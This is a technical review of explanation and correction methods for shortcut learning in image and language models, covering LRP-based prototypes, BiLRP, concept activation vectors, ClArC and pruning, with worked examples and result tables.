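Suppose a flamingo prototype has relevances of 5 for red, 3 for feathers and 1 for water, and a new image has 2, 3 and 4. The differences are −3, 0 and +3, so the network relied less on red and more on water than it typically does.

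For "carton", the most relevant channel in the prototype responded to the Chinese watermark. A separate cluster of unusual images showed cats sitting in cartons, and the network used the cats as evidence for "carton". The cats got their own prototype only when Dreyer and colleagues increased the number of prototypes. The researchers also found prototypes for lynxes behind fences and dogs with tennis balls, and labelling errors such as tigers in the class "tiger cat".

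In one finding by Dreyer and colleagues, the cue was blur, which has no outline. The network mistook a blurry image from an unrelated dataset for a tie. The image matched the prototype for "Windsor tie" because a channel for blur was highly relevant to both, and many training photographs of ties had a low resolution. This is encouraging, since none of the explanations that Adebayo and colleagues tested reliably revealed a blurred background. However, Dreyer and colleagues did not test whether their method could find an unknown blur under controlled conditions, and one misclassified image does not show how often blur changes the network's predictions.

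The table compares different inputs to the mixture model. It shows how well the prototypes obtained with each input assigned new images to the right class among eight related animal classes, such as different kinds of cat.

| Input to the mixture model | VGG | ResNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with the ε-rule | 56.4% | 66.5% | 71.3% |
| Gradient times input | 56.2% | 66.3% | 50.8% |
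| LRP with a composite | 42.3% | 56.5% | 50.2% |
| Highest activation | 27.5% | 39.5% | 36.1% |

Relevance clearly separates the classes better than activation does. The ε-rule and gradient times input give almost the same results on the two ReLU networks, as expected from two nearly equivalent methods. The composite does worse than the ε-rule, although composites usually give cleaner heatmaps, so the best rule for pixel heatmaps may not be the best for grouping a network's strategies.

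PCX has trouble with rare cues because estimating the spread of a cloud becomes unstable with few images. The analyst also has to choose the number of prototypes. Another option is to search for unusual channels as well as unusual images, as *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) does. In one medical dataset, it found a cluster of images with pacemakers and a set of neurons that focused on the pacemaker.

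### Searching a network with words

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses one network to describe the neurons of another. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most and uses CRP to crop them to the relevant part. It then converts the crops to vectors with a model such as CLIP, which represents images and text as vectors that can be compared, and averages them into one vector per neuron. An analyst can type "watermark" and get the neurons whose vectors are most similar to that word's vector. Because SemanticLens selects images by activation, it can miss the difference that relevance maximization showed for the safe.

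To audit a class, the analyst lists valid and spurious concepts and checks which ones the relevant neurons match. For the ImageNet class "ox", a ResNet-50 used neurons for horns and fur, but also for palm trees, carts and Indian people. Dreyer and colleagues tested the three spurious cues on generated images that contained no ox. A single cue rarely fooled the network, and the ox score separated these images from real ox photographs with an AUROC above 0.98. Combining all three cues fooled it more often. The AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the images.

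They then audited 26 more classes and found relevant neurons for spurious or background concepts in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". This shows that reliance on context is common, but not that it causes errors in all 26 classes.

SemanticLens also found neurons for a colour cast (reddish skin), blue plasters and rulers in a network that detects melanoma, a type of skin cancer. Reddish skin and plasters had high relevance for the non-melanoma class, while rulers had slightly more relevance for melanoma.

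### Mixed channels and uncertain names

All these methods become less useful if a channel or neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. If one channel responds to both long hair and light colour, restricting the backward pass to that channel will not separate the two.

*PURE* (2024) splits a neuron that responds to several features into "virtual" neurons with one meaning each. For a neuron that responds to both hairy dogs and mazes, it takes the images that activate the neuron most, identifies which lower-layer neurons contributed in each image, and clusters the images by these contributions. Each cluster defines one virtual neuron. This relies on the two features activating the neuron through different lower-layer neurons. For language models, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) instead gives a feature several descriptions when one is not enough.

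It also helps to know which neurons are mixed. SemanticLens divides a neuron's example images into two groups and computes 1 minus the cosine similarity between the groups' vectors, so a higher score suggests a more mixed neuron. In studies with more than 200 participants, this and related measures correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. Vision transformers and narrow networks tended to have more mixed neurons, so the methods may work less well on them.

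The names are another weak point. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that they named channels according to their own understanding of the example images, and another viewer might choose "long hair" where they chose "female". Automatic labels are more consistent, but they depend on CLIP and the list of candidate words. In the ox example, the neurons for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people initially matched nothing on the list, so the researchers had to inspect them by eye. The SemanticLens paper also gives the same neuron number in the same layer for both "long fur" and "Indian person", so either the neuron responds to both or one of the references is a mistake.

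A neuron can be correctly named and still carry only part of the cue. Dreyer and colleagues removed 40 of the 512 neurons in one layer of the melanoma network because their labels named spurious features. Adding a reddish hue still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%. The drop is also surprising because red skin had received positive relevance for that class. The hue may have acted through neurons that nobody had labelled as red.

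Changing activations inside the network can test more directly whether a channel has been named correctly. Achtibat and colleagues had found a channel for colourful plasters in a skin lesion classifier. They copied the hidden activations at the position of a plaster into 160 images without one. On average, the score for benign moles and the relevance of the plaster channel both rose. Replacing the plaster's activations with those of plain skin in 25 other images had the opposite effect. These results support both the channel's name and the suspicion that plasters influence the diagnosis. But the swap was possible because a plaster covers a definite patch of the image.

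## Auditing pretrained models and language models

The methods described so far mostly explain a score for a class, such as "horse" or "melanoma". Many image classifiers now start from a pretrained model, which has learned from a large collection of images without labels for the classifier's task. The pretrained model turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be useful for many tasks, and a developer trains a small classifier on these numbers. The pretrained model alone produces no class score to explain.

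A shortcut in a pretrained model can also do more damage than one in a single classifier. If the embedding represents a source tag strongly and the horse weakly, every classifier built on it is more likely to use the tag. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* therefore describes widely used models such as CLIP as a "single point of failure".

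### Explaining the similarity of two images

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, replaced the missing class score with a similarity score. If Φ(x) is the embedding of image x, the similarity of two images is the dot product

s(x, x') = Σ_k Φ_k(x) × Φ_k(x').

This is a sensible quantity to explain because simple classifiers depend on it. A linear support vector machine, for example, computes

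f(x) = Σ_i α_i s(x, x_i) + θ,

where the x_i are training images and the α_i and θ are learned numbers. If a text label makes two X-rays similar, that similarity enters the classifier's score directly.

The method for explaining similarity is BiLRP, which *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced. It assigns relevance to pairs of features, one from each image. BiLRP runs LRP once for every number in each embedding and combines the results:

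R_ij = Σ_k R_i^(k)(x) × R_j^(k)(x'),

where R_i^(k)(x) is the relevance of feature i in image x for the k-th number of its embedding.

Suppose two X-rays, A and B, each have a lung pattern of strength 1 and a text label of strength 1. The embedding has two numbers, lung and lung + 3 × text, so both embeddings are (1, 4) and the similarity is 1 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 17. LRP assigns 1 to the lung and 0 to the text for the first number, and 1 to the lung and 3 to the text for the second. BiLRP then divides the similarity of 17 as follows.

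| | Lung in B | Text in B |
|---|---|---|
| Lung in A | 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Text in A | 0 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 3 | 0 × 0 + 3 × 3 = 9 |

The two lungs account for only 2 of the 17 points. Erasing the text from B would lower the similarity to 5.

Two images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs between them, so Kauffmann and colleagues add up the relevance within patches and draw lines between the patches that contribute most. The analyst also has to choose which images to compare, since 1,000 images form 499,500 pairs.

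### Text, logos and people holding fish

They first examined PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. To imitate the early pandemic, when few COVID-19 scans were available, they combined 2,597 older X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with a GitHub collection of 342 scans with the disease and 193 without.

A classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's embeddings reached 88.6% accuracy on the test set, averaged over the two classes. It classified all the NIH scans correctly. On the GitHub scans, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it misclassified 10 of the 25 scans without COVID-19 (40%) as positive.

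BiLRP showed that pairs of COVID-19 scans had similar representations largely because of written annotations. Ordinary LRP heatmaps suggested why the classifier's false alarms were concentrated in the GitHub scans. Annotations in the upper right corner counted against COVID-19, but those on the GitHub scans without the disease did not match those on the NIH scans. This explanation is plausible, but Kauffmann and colleagues did not test it by erasing the annotations, and the GitHub scans also varied more in other ways.

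Their evidence is stronger for ordinary photographs. They compared CLIP with a network trained on labelled images and with SimCLR and BarlowTwins, two models that learn by giving similar embeddings to altered versions of the same image. All four used the ResNet-50 architecture. One task was to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and the other 16 kinds of fish.

CLIP represented two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the lower left corner. SimCLR and BarlowTwins used the truck itself. For some kinds of fish, all three models responded to the person holding the fish, and CLIP focused on the person's face. The table shows how accuracy changed when the logo or the presence of a person no longer helped to identify the class.

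| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added to all | Fish, original | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck experiment is an intervention test in which the logo was added to all 400 test images. This lowered the CLIP classifier's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, or 18 images, and 55.1% of its errors on the altered images were "garbage truck" predictions. For the other models, this share was below 15%.

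The fish results are harder to interpret because the images with people also had a different mix of classes. Even the network trained on labels lost 2 points. SimCLR scored 78.4% on images without people, almost the same as on images with them, so its drop isn't specific to people. The BarlowTwins results are better evidence, since it scored 75.6% on images with people and 81.1% on images without them.

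An auditor can list the features an embedding emphasises, but whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task the embedding is later used for. Text, for example, is not a shortcut for a classifier that has to read road signs.

### Correcting the pretrained model

To reduce CLIP's reliance on text, Kauffmann and colleagues removed the channels that responded most strongly to text in an early layer. Removing five raised accuracy on the truck images with logos from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original images was 85.2%. Removing one channel raised accuracy on the images with logos to only 83.8%. Removing 20 was worse than removing five, with 81.2% accuracy on both sets.

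With this approach, one correction could benefit every classifier built on the model. However, they reported its effect only on the truck task, so these results do not show whether it would reduce the false alarms on X-rays. The correction could also harm a classifier that needs to read text.

### Anomaly detectors that depend on noise

Factories use anomaly detectors to find defective products without collecting examples of every possible defect. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple detector called D2Neighbors, which compares a new image with images of defect-free products. Its anomaly score is roughly the squared pixel difference between the new image and the most similar defect-free images. They used five product categories on which it worked well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

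LRP first divides the anomaly score among the training images, with the nearest receiving the most, and then among the pixels. Adding a "virtual layer" that converts the image into frequencies and back helps show what kind of detail mattered. The layer leaves the score unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to frequencies, where high frequencies correspond to fine detail. Much of the relevance was on real defects, but some was on fine detail elsewhere, such as wood grain or individual toothbrush hairs.

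They then switched to a way of shrinking the photographs that smooths out fine detail. The new images were cleaner, but the detector missed 26% of defective products instead of 4%.

Suppose noise contributes 5 points to every anomaly score, a defect adds 3, and the detector raises an alarm above 6. A defective product scores 8, so the detector correctly flags it. If smoothing removes 4 points of noise, the same product scores 4 and passes inspection.

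The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found. A perfect score is 1. PatchCore is a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a pretrained network instead of pixels.

| Detector | Original images | New resizing | New resizing, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
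| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The correction in the last column was to blur all images before both training and testing, which removes the fine detail. This restored the scores of all four detectors.

Kauffmann and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect, but the noise differs from the source tag because it need not predict which products are defective. It can raise every score, and choosing a new alarm threshold might then recover some of the lost performance.

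They attribute these problems more to how the models learn than to the data. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and text in an image often helps with this. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn from random crops, which often contain a person in the centre but can miss a logo in the corner. This explanation is reasonable, but CLIP also learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

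Kauffmann and colleagues present their results as the first demonstration that Clever Hans effects are widespread in unsupervised learning (learning without task labels). But *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported that they were widespread in anomaly detectors, and attributed them mainly to the structure of the models. It also found that combining several flawed detectors reduced the effect.

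### What relevance shows in a text

For text, LRP assigns relevance to tokens instead of pixels. BiLRP also works for text embeddings, and *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) cites an application by Vasileiou and Eberle. A generative language model computes a logit for every possible next token, so an analyst usually explains the logit of the generated token.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses AttnLRP, the version of LRP for transformers, to explain the difference between a wrong token's logit and a correct token's. Negative relevance marks input that favoured the correct token, just as it marks input that favoured the subtracted class when LRP explains the difference between two class scores.

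In one example, the instructions prohibited commas, but the small language model Qwen3-0.6B gave a comma a higher score than the word "and". The word "commas" in the instructions should have counted against the comma, but it received no negative relevance. It did receive negative relevance in the larger Qwen3-4B.

Researchers collected 926 failures on four benchmarks covering instructions, mathematics, programming and tasks for AI agents. A usable failure needed an identifiable first wrong token and an alternative token that would return the model to a correct path. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1. Only about 196 failures (21%) met these conditions.

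For three of the benchmarks, the token heatmaps revealed a pattern in most of the usable cases. The most common pattern was too little relevance on an important token. Tracing relevance between layers still left many mathematical errors unexplained. On average, hiding about two of the most relevant tokens was enough to change the model's choice, so the heatmaps identified tokens that influenced it.

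Tan and colleagues also found that relevance became more negative in larger models, and concluded that these models had genuinely improved. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the relevances divide up the logit difference, which had itself become more negative as the larger models favoured the correct token.

This study examines failures rather than shortcuts. In some failures, an irrelevant token received too much relevance, which resembles a shortcut. However, a search limited to wrong answers can miss a Clever Hans predictor.

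### Removing unwanted behaviour from a small language model

LRP can also assign relevance to a model's neurons and weights. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, used this to decide which parts of a language model to remove. For each part, they computed

difference = mean relevance on general text − mean relevance on unwanted behaviour,

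and removed the parts with the lowest values. A neuron with relevances of 1 on general text and 4 on toxic text has a difference of −3. It would go before a neuron with relevances of 6 and 7, whose difference is −1, because the second neuron matters more for general text.

The first experiment tested this correction on OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, using 128 general texts and 93 prompts that had led to highly toxic responses. Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the layers concerned, lowered average toxicity without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text. In a second experiment, which used 53 prompts that caused repetitive output, removing about 7,000 individual weights, or 0.03%, reduced repetition on average with little loss in general performance.

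The effect varied between prompts, and the per-prompt results are for the same prompts that were used to choose what to remove, so new prompts would be a stronger test. Toxicity and repetition are unwanted outputs rather than shortcut features, which are cues that a model uses to predict a label. The experiment still shows that LRP can locate parts of a language model that contribute to a chosen behaviour.

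Hatefi and colleagues applied LRP to larger models, up to Llama-3-8B, but only to make them smaller. Using LRP to remove half of that model's weights reduced its average accuracy on a range of tasks from 63.9% to 55.2%. Wanda, a simpler method that uses weights and activations, reduced it to 57.1%.

### Shifting relevance towards images and sound

Models that combine text with images sometimes describe objects that are not in the image. Allouche and Keshet used AttnLRP to study whether such models rely too much on text. In a sample of 100 questions, image tokens received only 10% of the relevance in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

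Before the model produces each token, the correction, called LIME (unrelated to the attribution method of the same name), adjusts the keys and values in the model's attention layers to increase the relevance of the image or audio tokens. A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. LIME discards the adjustments after each token and does not change the model's weights.

LIME raised LLaVA's average accuracy from 79.8% to 87.9% on questions about whether an object is present in a photograph. On the hardest questions, about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the photograph, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 85.5%. When LLaVA described photographs, the share of sentences mentioning an absent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, but the share of present objects it mentioned also fell, from 75.2% to 72%. The gains were smaller for the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose accuracy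 on the object questions rose from 85.3% to 86.4%.

The share of relevance on image tokens rose from 10% to 17%, but LIME is designed to increase that relevance, so the rise is not independent evidence of improvement. The accuracy results are more convincing.

The hardest questions come close to testing for a shortcut, since a model that assumes every table has a fork on it is relying on context. But LIME does not identify specific cues. It treats all image tokens as potentially useful, so it could increase the model's reliance on a watermark if that were the shortcut.

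### Long answers and cues spread over a text

LRP explains one output score at a time, but a language model's answer can contain hundreds of tokens. The agent tasks that Tan and colleagues studied had inputs averaging 12,374 tokens. Explaining every token of a 500-token answer to such an input would produce about 6.3 million relevance scores. An analyst therefore has to choose which output tokens to explain.

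That choice is difficult when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Suppose a misleading phrase in the prompt influences the first reasoning step, and the final answer follows from that step. A heatmap for the answer may mark the reasoning instead of the phrase that caused it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet handle errors that build up over several steps.

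Tracing relevance between hidden states also takes longer as the input grows. Tan and colleagues found that the time needed in Qwen3-8B rose from 0.04 seconds for 63 tokens to 13.33 seconds for 1,508. A simple heatmap of the input requires less computation because it needs only one backward pass.

Some cues have no particular place in the text. If a classifier relied on an essay's length or formal tone, the relevance would be spread thinly over many words. In natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, models often use the number of words the sentences share as a shortcut. A heatmap may mark the shared words, but these words are also valid evidence, so the heatmap doesn't show that the model is only counting them.

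*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) approaches this problem without LRP. A language model proposes cues, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains the cue. The method keeps the cues that are statistically linked to a label, then has a language model rewrite texts to remove each cue without changing the correct label. If the classifier's confidence in the linked label falls, the classifier relied on the cue.

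The method was tested with ten cues on two text classifiers for natural language inference. It confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, including word overlap and negation. The classifiers differed even though both had learned from the same dataset, so a statistical link in the data is not enough to show that a classifier relies on a cue. The method can test cues that a heatmap cannot display clearly, but it can find only cues that a language model proposes and a program can check.

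### Closed weights and model size

LRP needs a model's weights and activations. Many commercial language models are available only through a service that returns text, so outside auditors can run intervention tests on them but not LRP. Auditors also cannot rely on heatmaps supplied by the developer, because a developer can make them misleading.

Testing an open model is a poor substitute for testing a closed one. CLIP relied on the garbage truck logo while SimCLR and BarlowTwins did not, even though all three used the same basic architecture. A shortcut found in an open model may therefore be absent from a closed one, which may have others.

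The evidence from LRP is also limited to fairly small models. The pretrained image models in which Kauffmann and colleagues found shortcuts were ResNet-50 networks. Hatefi and colleagues corrected a language model with 125 million parameters, and the largest models in the other two LRP studies had language components of about 8 billion parameters. Achtibat and colleagues had run AttnLRP on the larger Mixtral, but to test the accuracy of its heatmaps. None of these language-model experiments used LRP to find an unknown shortcut from the training data and then confirmed it with an intervention test. Kauffmann and colleagues consider the extension from images to language models straightforward, but they did not test it.

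## Suppressing a shortcut inside a trained model

Once an intervention test has confirmed a shortcut, one remedy is to retrain the model on better data, but this can be expensive, and someone who downloaded the model may not have its training data. Several methods instead change what the trained model computes, with little or no further training. The simplest removes whole channels, as Kauffmann and colleagues did to make CLIP less sensitive to text. This works poorly if a channel also responds to something useful, or if many channels each carry a little of the shortcut feature. A direction in a hidden layer is often a better target because it can combine many neurons.

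### Fitting a concept activation vector

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in one layer's activation space that points from images without a concept to images with it. To fit a CAV for a source tag, an analyst runs images with and without the tag through the network and stores the activations at the chosen layer. The analyst labels each image t = 1 if the tag is present and t = 0 if not.

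The traditional way to compute a CAV is to train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations and use its weights as the vector. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show that these weights can point in the wrong direction, because a good classifier also uses neurons that have nothing to do with the tag.

Suppose the activation of neuron 1 is the tag's strength plus the background brightness, and neuron 2 measures only the brightness. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 isolates the tag, so the classifier's weights are (1, −1). But adding a tag to an image changes only neuron 1, so the tag's direction is (1, 0). A correction should use this direction instead of the classifier's weights, because it has to undo the change the tag makes to the activations.

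Pahde and colleagues therefore use the covariance between the activations and the label:

v = cov(a, t) / var(t).

With a yes-or-no label, this is the mean activation for images with the tag minus the mean for images without it. In the example, brightness has the same average in both sets, so it cancels and the result is (1, 0). Noise unrelated to the label also cancels, given enough images.

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) compared both kinds of CAV with the change in activations caused by adding a cue to an image. They used cosine similarity, which is 0 for directions at a right angle. For a green box in computer-generated pictures of birds, the covariance CAV scored 0.82 in a ResNet18, and the CAV from the classifier's weights scored 0.10. For light reflections in photographs of skin lesions, the scores were 0.62 and 0.34.

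These CAVs came from pairs of images that differed only in the cue. With ordinary images from the dataset, the covariance CAV for the green box fell to 0.56. In another network, EfficientNet-B0, the covariance CAV for plasters fell to −0.08, so it was almost unrelated to the effect of a plaster. This is probably because averaging removes only noise that is independent of the label. If plasters appear mostly beside benign moles, the difference between the means also includes the difference between benign moles and other lesions. The same correlation made plasters a shortcut, so pasting the cue onto images that lack it is worth the effort.

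### Projective ClArC

Anders and colleagues introduced Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a family of corrections that use a CAV. The projective version needs no retraining. It replaces the activations a at one layer with

h(a) = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz,

where v is the CAV scaled to length 1, z is the mean activation of clean images and I is the identity matrix. The first term removes everything that lies along v. The other term puts back the amount that an average clean image has there.

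Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), the clean mean is z = (1, 0.5) and an image has activations a = (2, 1). The image's component along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the clean mean's is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. The correction therefore subtracts one unit of v from a, which gives (1.4, 0.2), and leaves the clean mean unchanged.

If the valid evidence for a horse lies along the first axis, the correction has reduced it from 2 to 1.4. This happens whenever the valid direction and the shortcut direction are not at right angles. The correction can also reduce valid evidence in clean images. An image with no tag and activations (3, 0.25) also has a component of 2 along v, so it loses the same amount and becomes (2.4, −0.55).

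The method assumes that clean images do not vary along v. Bareeva and colleagues tested this on 500 clean images per dataset and found considerable variation. Birds of one species activated the green-box CAV even when the picture contained no box, and pale skin or white patches activated the CAV for reflections.

To suppress several shortcut features at once, the method projects out all their CAVs together:

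h(a) = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z),

where the columns of V are the CAVs. The inverse in the middle prevents the method from subtracting overlapping parts twice. But each added CAV removes another direction that valid features may share. Bareeva and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on ten bird species, with ten background objects as shortcut features for one of them. Suppressing all ten objects lowered accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%, which is worse than guessing.

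Projective ClArC needs only a set of images with the cue, a set without it and one extra matrix operation per prediction. Augmentative and Right Reason ClArC use the same CAV but retrain the network.

### Applying the projection only when needed

Reactive ClArC, which Bareeva and colleagues developed, applies the projection only if an image meets a condition. They tested three:

- the network predicts a class that is associated with the shortcut feature
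- a linear classifier detects the shortcut feature in the activations
- both of these are true

The class condition helps when a feature is a shortcut for one class but valid for another. In their illustration, a network uses hurdles to recognise horses, and its representation of hurdles overlaps with its representation of stripes. Suppressing the hurdle direction for every input would make zebras harder to recognise, so the correction runs only when the network predicts "horse". Classifier weights are better for detecting the feature, as Pahde and colleagues point out, but the covariance gives a better direction for the projection.

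The table shows accuracy on skin lesion photographs after correction for reflections, plasters and skin markers. Bareeva and colleagues tested on clean photographs and on a separate set in which they added a reflection to every image.

| Network and test images | No correction | Projective | Reactive, class condition | Reactive, both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
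| ResNet18, reflection | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 50.3% |
| VGG16, clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% |
| VGG16, reflection | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 84.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, reflection | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 63.0% |

Projective ClArC lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 16 to 34 percentage points. The reactive version with both conditions lowered it by less than one point, but it also improved accuracy little on the photographs with reflections, and almost not at all for ResNet18. With the class condition alone, accuracy improved more on the photographs with reflections but fell by up to 6.7 points on clean ones. A strict condition thus protects clean images partly by leaving more of the affected ones uncorrected. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions sometimes fail to trigger when they should.

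When the condition is met, the projection is as crude as before, so the image at (2, 1) still becomes (1.4, 0.2) and loses valid evidence. The extra computation is moderate, because the network processes the image once to check the condition and then repeats only the layers after the correction.

LRP could supply more precise conditions, such as high relevance on the shortcut feature or a match with a prototype that an analyst has marked as faulty. Bareeva and colleagues proposed both but did not test them.

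### Subtracting relevance from the score

Chormai and colleagues correct the score and leave the activations alone. They subtract the relevance of a DRSA subspace, such as the one that captured the watermark on cartons. If the columns of U are the directions of that subspace and c contains each neuron's relevance per unit of activation, then

corrected score = f(x) − (Uᵀa) · (Uᵀc).

If the propagation rules conserve relevance, this equals the total relevance of the remaining subspaces. The correction needs images of the class but no watermark labels, although an analyst has to recognise the watermark's subspace. Each corrected prediction needs a backward pass to the chosen layer.

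Applying both corrections to the ClArC example shows how they differ. Suppose the rest of the network computes 2 × (first activation) + (second activation), so c = (2, 1) and the image at (2, 1) scores 5. The subspace is the single direction v = (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting its relevance, 2 × 2 = 4, leaves a score of 1. Projective ClArC moves the activations to (1.4, 0.2), which gives a score of 3. The difference of 2 is what ClArC puts back for an average clean image.

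Subtraction adds nothing back, so the clean mean would also fall, from 2.5 to 0.5. The method is safe only if clean images have almost no relevance in the subspace. The carton subspace did not fully meet this condition, because some clean cartons had more relevance there than cartons with the watermark. Subtraction would penalise those clean cartons.

A cue's relevance can also differ from the effect of removing it. In the small network worked by hand earlier, erasing the strong tag lowered the score by 2, from 7 to 5, although the tag's relevance was 6.

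### Pruning what approved images never use

All the corrections so far require someone to have found the shortcut. In *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) consider a user who has downloaded a model and does not know what its shortcut is. The user has a small set of images on which both the predictions and the heatmaps look right, because none of the images contains the shortcut feature.

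The proposed solution is to weaken whatever the approved images do not use. For each weight w, the method balances two aims: the contributions on approved images should stay close to the original ones, and the weight should be small. In simplified form, it minimises

E[a²] (w − w_old)² + λw²,

where E[a²] is the mean squared activation of the input neuron on the approved images and λ sets the strength of the pruning. Setting the derivative to zero gives

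w = w_old × E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ).

With λ = 1, the outgoing weights of a horse neuron with a mean squared activation of 9 shrink to 90% of their original values, while a tag neuron that is never active on the approved images loses all its influence.

The general version of the rule also includes a term from LRP or a similar attribution method. Linhardt and colleagues assume this term is independent of the activation, which makes it drop out, so their final formula contains no relevance scores. The heatmaps matter only because the user relied on them to approve the images.

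This pruning would not remove a neuron that responds to both horses and tags. An improved version, PCA-EGEM, uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which the approved images vary most, then shrinks the directions with little variation. On handwritten digits, pruning individual neurons worked when the shortcut was a small patch of pixels, but lowered accuracy when it was blur, a colour shift or a missing part of the digit. PCA-EGEM worked for all of these shortcuts.

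The main experiments used 700 correctly classified clean images per class, repeating images when a class had too few. Linhardt and colleagues set the pruning strength without seeing the shortcut, choosing the strongest pruning that lowered accuracy on held-out clean images by no more than 5%. They then added the shortcut feature to test images of every class. On the digits, this lowered the original network's accuracy by about 30%, while the pruned networks were almost unaffected. On skin lesions with coloured patches, PCA-EGEM was the only method that raised accuracy on the altered images by more than ten points, though some reliance on the patches remained. Ordinary fine-tuning on the clean images hardly helped, so leaving a cue out of new training data does not stop a network from relying on it. No method improved on the original network when the shortcut was a grey frame around photographs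 of mountain bikes.

The method also worked on text. Linhardt and colleagues added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion." to a quarter of the positive film reviews in a training set. The resulting classifier was right on 92.4% of ordinary test reviews but only 50% when every review ended with that sentence. After pruning with 2,000 clean reviews, the accuracies were 90.1% and 88.8%. The classifier had relied on "fine", which its tokenizer splits off from "unrefined", and the shortcut did not develop when they left "unrefined" out of the sentence.

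This approach cannot distinguish a rare valid feature from an unused one. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 in 2% of the approved images and is inactive in the rest. Its mean squared activation is 0.5, so with λ = 1 its weights shrink to a third of their original values, whether it detects an unusual breed of horse or a tag that the user overlooked.

After pruning, a hair colour classifier found more of the blond people in groups it had often missed, such as men and people wearing neckties. Before pruning, it had treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair. But the pruned classifier found fewer blond people who wore hats or appeared in blurry photographs, where the hair is hard to see and weaker cues help.

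### Rewriting a layer with one pair of images

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, edit the weights directly. Their method needs at least one image that contains the shortcut feature and a cleaned copy of it without that feature. It changes a layer so that the original image produces the output that the cleaned copy produced.

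Let k* be the layer's input for the image with the cue, and let W be its weights. The new weights are

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ,

where Λ is a vector that the method learns and C = Σ kkᵀ summarises the inputs k that the layer receives from many images. The factor C⁻¹ steers the change away from directions that other images use.

For example, suppose a layer has two inputs, horse and tag, and weights (1, 2). A clean horse gives the input (1, 0) and the output 1. A horse with a tag gives the input (1, 1) and the output 3, but the output should also be 1. If C summarises nine clean horses and one with a tag, its rows are (10, 1) and (1, 1), and C⁻¹k* = (0, 1), so the edit can change only the tag's weight. With Λ = −2, the new weights are (1, 0), and both images give 1. Without C, the edit would change both weights by −1, and a clean horse would give 0.

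The attribution step determines which layer to edit. It uses Integrated Gradients, not LRP, to divide the difference between the outputs for the two images among the neurons of each layer. The method then edits the layer where the attribution is strongest along the direction of the edit. It repeats both steps until the difference is small enough or overall accuracy falls by more than a set limit.

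In one test, Yang and colleagues added a faint logo to half the training images of one class in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. A network that ignores the logo should be equally accurate on images with and without it.

| Correction | Cleaned images | All classes | Affected class, no logo | Affected class, with logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.0% | 94.4% | 100.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 20 | 93.5% | 89.0% | 99.6% |
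| Projective ClArC | 20 | 88.3% | 16.9% | 17.1% |
| Rectification | 1 | 92.9% | 94.3% | 96.2% |
| Rectification | 20 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.4% |

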